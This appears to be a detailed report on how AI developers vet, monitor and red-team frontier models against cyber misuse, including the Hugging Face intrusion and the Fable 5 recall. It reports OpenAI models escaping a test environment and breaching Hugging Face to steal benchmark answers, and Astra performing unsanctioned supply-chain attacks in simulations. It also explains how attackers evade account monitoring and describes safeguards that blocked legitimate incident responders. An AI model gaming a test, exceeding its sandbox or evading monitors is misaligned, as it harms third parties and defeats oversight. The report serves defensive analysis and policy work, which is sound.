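OpenAI has since narrowed the arrangement that produced the Astra figures. It now loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for Blue customers. Both are rated High for cybersecurity, one level below Astra. Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue unless the customer's organisation also has approval for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red to be switched on. An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets no more exploit help from Astra than an ordinary customer does, and has to use a weaker model for that work.

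### What an identity check can't show

The vetting of a penetration-testing firm is much more thorough than OpenAI's 2025 ID check, but it can't establish intent. A tester with certificates, a clean background check and a respectable employer can still decide to break into a system without permission.

Approving a team also doesn't establish that it has permission for each test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. The team makes this promise when it applies, so the promise doesn't prove that the owner of a particular network agreed to a later test.

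A customer's purpose can also change after approval, such as when an employee falls out with the firm or new owners take over. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That only helps if Anthropic notices the misuse, and a dishonest tester has good reason to keep his requests within what his tier allows.

Even a perfect check on applicants can't prevent misuse through stolen accounts, because the thief gets the access that came with approval. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes both compromised accounts and approved customers who go beyond their agreed scope. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves take over 1 in every 1,000 approved accounts each year. A programme with 500 accounts would average one theft every two years, and one with 5,000 would average five a year. This is a good reason to cap the number of users in the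 most permissive tiers, as Anthropic does.

The check can also malfunction. Around August 2026 OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited the people affected to apply again, but did not say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed. This is not a known case of attackers gaining access, but it does mean that approval was less reliable than it seemed.

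### The Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion in July 2026 showed how vetting can fail defenders who haven't yet gone through it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion.

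OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that guard the public service. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, then broke into its production database and took them. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had been fixated on solving the test. The company tightened its controls on such experiments and paused internal work that didn't comply.

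Hugging Face's responders had to analyse a mass of records, including the intruder's real commands and exploit code. They first sent this material to frontier models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, but Willison (2026) guesses in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they were Anthropic and OpenAI.

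One of OpenAI's models, running with loosened restrictions, attacked Hugging Face, which then couldn't get help from the restricted models on sale. Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. He adds that Chinese open-weight models seem to have no such restrictions, and that users could probably remove any by retraining the models. Safeguards that only restrict people who comply with them may therefore make everyone less safe.

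The complaint about defenders' access is hard to rebut, because the responders were doing work that both companies say they want to help with. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, and malware analysis is one of the tasks OpenAI's scheme is meant to support. The episode is much weaker evidence that safeguards fail to hinder criminals. OpenAI had turned off its own protections for the test, and an outsider who tried the same attack with the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to get past them. Hugging Face also contained the intrusion with the open model, so the blocks probably only slowed its response.

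Trusted Access for Cyber was already five months old, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the intrusion. Companies can't sensibly wait until they need access to apply. Even a two-day wait, which Anthropic now aims for with Defense Access, would have lasted the whole weekend. The companies most likely to apply in advance already have a security team. The rest depend on classifiers that can recognise incident response without information about who is doing it.

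### Who gets left out

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the current rules do exclude some honest defenders.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept individual applications for the tier meant for penetration testing, even though a freelance tester may do the same work as a large consultancy, often for clients who can't afford one. A new firm may also have to wait until it has been registered for a year, unless it can show that it is accredited or has been credited with finding a vulnerability.

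Access also depends on where defenders are. OpenAI says it is restricting access in "high-risk jurisdictions", although hospitals and water companies there need protection as much as those elsewhere. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a team testing a power grid in another country would have to accept US involvement in deciding which tools it can use.

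Security requirements can exclude people by accident. In a forum thread called *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in OpenAI's scheme since April reported that his work email address didn't qualify for the account protection the scheme now required. On the advice of OpenAI's support staff, he opened a new account with a personal address, but it failed verification. Another user, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, described losing more than a month's approved access because of a technical fault at OpenAI, applying again as instructed, and learning that he was now ineligible. Both users were describing their own cases, which don't show how common such problems are.

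In April OpenAI said that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. Its criteria for Daybreak now include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement and probably favours well-known companies. OpenAI has in effect accepted that it must decide some cases centrally if it is to offer more dangerous abilities.

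Strict rules are defensible because many of those that exclude honest newcomers also exclude fake ones. A criminal can register a company in an afternoon, but meeting a requirement to wait a year and find two certified testers takes much more time and money. If OpenAI or Anthropic dropped those requirements, freelancers and start-ups would benefit, but so would criminals posing as start-ups. Attackers would also have more approved accounts to steal. The case for strictness is strongest for tools that write whole chains of exploits and much weaker for incident response, where a mistaken approval helps an attacker less.

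People without access can still benefit when others have it. A clinic with no security staff would not apply for Daybreak Red, but it may buy protection from a vendor that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Daybreak* website also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. However, volunteers whose applications were rejected still lack access despite this funding.

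Better procedures for rejected applicants might help legitimate defenders who fail verification. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff couldn't override the result. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, and those who don't qualify for a higher tier get any lower tier they qualify for. Retries also give fraudsters another chance, but this helps them little if the evidence has to come from a public registry they can't edit.

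## Watching accounts over time

Vetting happens before a customer starts using the model, and most customers never go through it. A developer can learn more by watching what an account does over days or weeks, which is the only way to detect some attacks.

### Harmless steps that add up

Over two weeks, someone might ask a model which email service a government ministry uses, how to word a notice asking staff to sign in again, how to copy a whole mailbox to another server, and how to sort 50,000 messages by sender. IT departments do all of these things, so a classifier that judges each request alone should probably allow all four. But a person who read them together would suspect the user of stealing the ministry's mail.

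Security specialists call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to map these chains and find the bottlenecks, the steps where a model's help would make the most difference. Strict checks on those steps make sense, but they miss an attacker who already has a way into the target system and wants the model's help with the laborious work that follows.

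OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns. It has examined three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether GPT-6 Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

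Pooling an account's requests, which means judging them together, can make an operation easier to detect. In a made-up example, an operation takes 20 steps, a classifier has a 5 per cent chance of flagging each one, and two flags trigger a review. If the system looks at only four steps, the chance of a review is 1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 1.4 per cent. If it looks at all 20 together, the chance is about 26 per cent.

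An attacker can undo much of this by spreading the work across several accounts. With four steps on each of five accounts, the chance that any account triggers a review is only about 7 per cent, unless the developer links the accounts.

Pooling also catches honest people. A programmer whose requests the classifier flags only 0.5 per cent of the time, a tenth of the attacker's rate, has about a 59 per cent chance of collecting two flags over 400 requests. A sensible system therefore has to take into account the number of flags, how serious they are and how close together they come. The calculation assumes that flags are independent, which real ones aren't. It also leaves out the main advantage of a careful review, which is that someone who reads the steps in order may recognise a purpose that no count of flags would reveal.

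### From a flag to a ban

When an account's behaviour crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review of the account and, in certain cases, have a person review it. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, can count against an account. OpenAI may also act on dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of requests moving towards harm.

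The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for verified access, or withdraw advanced cyber capabilities. Astra also has a stricter refusal boundary for such accounts. In the most worrying cases, the company suspends or bans the account. Inviting the user to apply for verified access is a good idea because it gives an honest penetration tester a way to supply the missing facts. OpenAI nevertheless calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work.

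According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an API customer's access to models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity if the customer's traffic looks suspicious enough. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends have to contact support. A week without access could be a serious problem for a business whose product depends on the model, and a worse one for a team responding to a break-in.

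### Telling end users apart

Many API customers are businesses with their own users. A tutoring company might send questions from 100,000 students through one account. If one student starts building malware, OpenAI sees suspicious traffic from the company.

The company can separate the student's requests from everyone else's by attaching a safety identifier to each one. This identifier is a string of characters that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells businesses to create it by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns text into a scrambled string and always gives the same result for the same text, so OpenAI can link a student's requests without receiving the student's name. If people can try a product without logging in, the business can send a session identifier instead.

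Identifiers are optional, but businesses that don't use them risk losing access for the whole organisation because of one person. If a business does use them, OpenAI may cut off only that person, after human review and warnings. OpenAI had asked for end-user identifiers on its app registration form in 2022, but the threat of losing access is probably more persuasive than that request.

The method depends on the business to assign identifiers. Someone who opens a second account with the tutoring company will probably get a new identifier, and a session identifier may last for only one visit. A dishonest business could also invent a new identifier for every request, though all the suspicious traffic would still come from its own API account.

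### Misuse in 2025

Developers publish accounts of some of the misuse they catch. In August, Anthropic (2025) described fraud cases that included a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards, and someone who used AI to analyse data taken by malware and build profiles of the victims. In these cases, criminals used AI to do part of the work in a familiar kind of crime.

The model did much more in a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into targets around the world. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the model ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole login details and made tactical decisions, and that people stepped in at only a few key moments.

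Anthropic compared that operation with 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts most often used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 67.3 per cent of them did so. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already entered. But the share of attackers Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

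The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The November attackers used 30, comparable to many medium-risk attackers, yet Anthropic gave them the maximum risk score of 100. The most dangerous attackers stood out because they built software around the model that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A monitor that looks for long, largely automatic sequences should therefore do better than one that counts suspicious topics.

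### The cases of 2026

By 2026, this way of working had spread from states to criminals and individuals. The cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attackers | What they used AI for | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies, consistent with the hacking group Midnight Blizzard | Phishing, maintaining malware, extracting and sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African authority |
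| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion | Exploring victims' systems and extracting data | More than a terabyte stolen from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Scouting foreign governments, finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits | About 50 organisations targeted; students' and citizens' personal data stolen |
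| One French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) | Breaking into political and media organisations, and building a search engine for stolen personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; about 140,000 records exposed in one theft, including people's political opinions |
| A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking firms | Attacking about 30 AI companies in roughly four days | API keys for several providers' models stolen from one AI vendor |

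When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, its makers normally lose time replacing it. The attackers in the Russian operation automated this work with AI agents, which watched for detections and rebuilt the malware until it passed unnoticed again. The operators mostly just adjusted the automated process.

Criminals also became faster. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. After breaching a software company, another affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

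The Chinese-speaking group used Claude to run an automated search for flaws in security products and network equipment, which is closer to what developers fear from frontier models. One part of the search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The attackers confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product in their own laboratory. Anthropic still thinks AI's help across the whole kill chain is a more pronounced risk than its ability to write exploits at scale. The operations relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing rather than any entirely new kind of attack, but they needed far less human labour.

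The attackers in all these cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is mildly encouraging for the stricter safeguards. But Fable went on sale only in June, and anyone who could already do the work with Opus had little reason to risk setting off Fable's classifiers. The cases also make Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 seem less reassuring, since attackers did serious damage with models from the same family. However, some Opus models on sale during those months had weaker protection than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6, for example, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests.

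OpenAI's main published case from the second half of 2026 concerned theft from the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, operators manipulated its models into revealing their hidden reasoning, apparently to help train or improve another model. The operators didn't break into OpenAI's systems or reach stored conversations. The earliest activity was in the first week of July, and OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted the campaign.

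### How attackers get noticed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: automated detection, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The company doesn't say which of them first exposed the intrusions in the table. It does say that it found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

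Two OpenAI cases from October 2025 show why outside information helps. OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to support phishing and write scripts, apparently to serve Chinese intelligence. Their activity overlapped with that of groups known to security companies. Someone had also reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address behind at least one account, which is much less ambiguous evidence than a request for help with a script. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connected accounts used to develop malware to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

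Anthropic's reports give only a rough idea of how long attackers stay active. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. Stopping attackers after weeks is very slow when a break-in can take three hours. In most of these cases Anthropic prevented further harm, but only after the attackers had stolen data. It has more time to stop propaganda campaigns, because their operators plan and write material before it reaches an audience. Anthropic disrupted several campaigns at that stage.

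Stolen API keys make it harder to monitor accounts over time. The hacktivist used only other people's keys, so his requests mixed with the owners' legitimate traffic. Several of the other attackers switched to a victim's keys as soon as they had them. Anthropic points out that a thief can resell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at someone else's expense, and that the activity is attributed to the key's owner. The thief also gets the clean history of an established business. That history can help expose him, since hacking should stand out in an accounting firm's traffic, but it will stand out much less in a security company's.

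Attackers also divide their work among different developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as increasingly common, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated in February that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. This makes detection harder in the same way as dividing 20 steps among five accounts, but here no single company can put the steps back together. Anthropic shares intelligence about the operations it disrupts with other companies and the authorities where it considers this appropriate. That helps them recognise an attacker later, but it doesn't let them see the whole operation as it happens.

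### What published cases leave out

These reports cover only attackers who were caught, so they can't show what share of attackers the developers miss. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or novel, and warns that they aren't typical. The 832 banned accounts are only those for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The rise in higher-risk attackers could be partly due to better detection or fuller records.

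It is also hard to tell how much harm AI added. Russian spies and data thieves were capable long before they had Claude, and nobody can rerun their operations without it. The strongest evidence of uplift is probably the hacktivist, because one person kept up a campaign against dozens of organisations while building a large data platform. Some of the reported damage is based only on the attackers' claims, such as that they could control the charging of electric cars at people's homes. Developers also have an interest in looking vigilant, although it is unflattering to report that criminals used their product for weeks.

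### The privacy cost

A developer needs some record of last week's requests to connect them with today's. Keeping one conflicts with zero data retention, which many banks, healthcare providers and law firms want because their prompts can contain confidential information.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it prioritized detection by requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar or greater ability, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Business customers could keep zero retention for older models, but only in workspaces without access to the new ones.

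Many businesses objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it led Microsoft to restrict its internal use of the models and kept some regulated companies from adopting them. Anthropic replied that sophisticated misuse becomes visible only across many interactions. It also said that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from its business customers, and that it found such misuse difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. The second argument is more persuasive to a bank, because the records would help protect the bank's own account.

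OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledged that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Customers can keep their prompts and answers on their own systems, or have OpenAI store them encrypted while the customers hold the keys. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet published the technical details, so outsiders couldn't check that the system worked as described.

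Two weeks later Anthropic changed course. After talking to more than 100 business customers, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside Fable 5.1. The scheme keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys and to have the review fully automated, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

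Anthropic still applies its standard retention policies to commercial customers of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and offers the new scheme to organisations that have difficulty letting Anthropic hold their data. Under the scheme, a record of the conversations still exists, but it is kept in a different place. Willing reports that Anthropic also made a larger, temporary concession by letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the scheme became available to them, which Anthropic planned to happen in phases from the autumn.

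### Detection without stored conversations

A developer that stores nothing can still check each request as it arrives. OpenAI adds extra blocks on individual requests for zero-retention customers, so they may get an error partway through an answer. It also limits their access if suspicious activity passes a threshold, either for one end user or for the whole organisation. To do that, it must keep some tally of warnings, though not the conversations themselves.

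Keeping only a tally of flags preserves much of the system's ability to detect misuse. In the example of the 20 steps, the system needs only the number of flags to reach its 26 per cent chance of a review. But it can't connect steps that never raised a flag, such as the four questions about the ministry's email. Reviewers also can't read the surrounding conversation, which might have cleared an honest customer. And a developer that discovers a new kind of jailbreak can't search old traffic for people who have already used it.

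Some API requests are hard to connect because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. It can check these requests only one at a time and can't automatically pause the conversations they belong to.

Customer-controlled storage should restore much of what zero retention loses, as long as the developer's automated checks can read it. The weakness is in how flagged material gets reviewed. Anthropic lets businesses choose the reviewer, because regulations or internal policies may keep outsiders from seeing the material. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that the reviewer "needs to be one of their own". This works well against a thief with a stolen key, because the business wants to find the thief, but badly if the business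 is a front for criminals or the disloyal employee is the reviewer.

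## How safeguards are tested, and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Developers look for gaps in their safeguards by attacking them, and invite outsiders to do the same. In June 2026 one such gap led the US government to force Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the gap mattered.

### How OpenAI attacked GPT-6 Astra

Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. An intrusion takes many different steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one of them is of limited use. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it tries to make them so slow and expensive to find that few attackers will succeed.

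Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks it already knew about and found no material weakening of the safeguards. Software companies use the same method, called regression testing, to check that old bugs haven't come back. OpenAI then tried systematic variations on established attacks. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations got Astra to complete an exploit on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws on which it scores 100 per cent with looser safeguards.

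An automated search for new methods was more productive, finding further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them. The tests covered the model and its outer safeguards together, so the new jailbreaks had bypassed the outer safeguards as well as the model's own refusals.

One measured part of this automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a thousand Nvidia A100 chips for a little over eight days. The figure covers only running Astra, not the models that attacked it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search. The smaller figure for Astra doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI searched less, because it is a partial count and the company's attacker models had become more efficient.

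In much of the internal testing, testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the policies behind its safeguards, which no customer can do. This let them see why an attempt had failed and adjust the next one. An outsider should need longer to find the same jailbreak, but has no time limit and needs to find only one.

Four private firms also attacked Astra, using a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI rated the results on whether a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that its policies prohibit and, if so, how much of its skill the model retained. A prompt contorted enough to get past the safeguards can also make the model worse at the task. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI measured the retained skill with ExploitBench.

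None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met the criteria. This is encouraging, but they may have found jailbreaks that produced prohibited help of poor quality, and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent testing.

### Fable 5 before its launch

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic said that someone probably would eventually. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

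A failed search is evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but it can't show that there are none. As an invented example, suppose people with the testers' skills need 1,000 hours on average to find one. Testers who searched for 3,000 hours would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. If 200 equally skilled outsiders then searched the released model for 50 hours each, they could expect to find about ten in their combined 10,000 hours. A popular model attracts far more attackers than the number of testers any developer can hire.

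Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how much effort it takes to find a successful prompt, which is what matters most to a developer trying to keep criminals out.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence has since tested Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get help with 7,826 harmful aims, and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most of the attacks. The aims covered ten kinds of harm, so the study tested the models' general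 resistance more than their cyber safeguards.

### What Britain's testers found

AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, has often had more success against OpenAI's cyber safeguards than the four firms had with Astra. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI gave them, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

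GPT-5.6 did no better at first. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, as the security vendor Penligent reports from OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks, so they would probably have counted as serious under the two questions OpenAI later applied to Astra. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

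Several hundred thousand GPU-hours of automated search evidently cannot replace a few skilled human testers. Astra's clean result came from private firms, so it doesn't show how the model would have held up against AISI's team.

The longer trend is more favourable to developers. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement about two years of AISI's tests, described huge improvements in protection, though testers could still bypass every system in some way. Davies said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose about 40-fold over six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies therefore credited the gains to developers' engineering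 work on their safeguards.

Attack methods are improving too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In September it reported that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testing for jailbreaks can miss such behavior because nobody has to trick the model into it.

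### Who reports a jailbreak, and to whom

After a release, developers rely partly on outsiders to find flaws they missed. OpenAI and Anthropic offer rewards for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can bind them even after the developer has fixed the problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this arrangement protects developers' reputations more than the public. The agreement may also stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

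When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in the model. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other developers what they found, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, it has itself argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

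Other developers do less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### Three days on sale

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. The company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

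On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

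The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain.

At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive under export control law. It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models remained available.

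Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described "significant progress" in the negotiations and said that Anthropic had committed to working on standards for security assessments (*Fable's return and fallout*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

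### How serious was Amazon's finding?

The government's alarm is understandable given what officials knew that Thursday. Only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skill, which Anthropic rates above that of all but the best human experts. Amazon was now telling officials that those safeguards had failed, and sources told Axios that it had reached portions of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

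Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked no unusual capabilities. It tested weaker models on the same vulnerabilities, and many, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also find them. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. In its statement on the day of the directive, Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known.

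This is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence that nobody could have got anything dangerous with the same technique. A technique that reveals easy flaws in one program might, in another, reveal hard flaws that only Fable's underlying model could find. Anthropic says the technique only let through requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless, and left the protection against truly harmful requests intact. Trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find would check this directly, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test.

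Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who saw only routine defensive work in Amazon's report, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reader chosen by both sides. But her opinion deserves serious consideration because she runs Luta Security and helped establish the industry's norms for disclosing vulnerabilities.

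The government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. If Anthropic is right that these testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, then the government withdrew a model that its own specialists considered well protected, and the new classifier wasn't what made the model safe to sell.

On the published evidence, the finding was minor and the recall was disproportionate. Anthropic warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new frontier releases would stop. That is probably right, since every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. But the company was asking officials to trust its assessment of a risk they had no agreed way to measure, and at the time they had little other evidence.

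### A scale for jailbreaks

As a remedy, Anthropic has proposed a common scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It published a draft after Fable 5's return and is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

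| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into a real attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
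| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or well known it is.

The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. For example, the assessor may raise it if a single output is dangerous by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. The level may also go up if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness.

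*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated level 4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in tutorials, is rated level 0.

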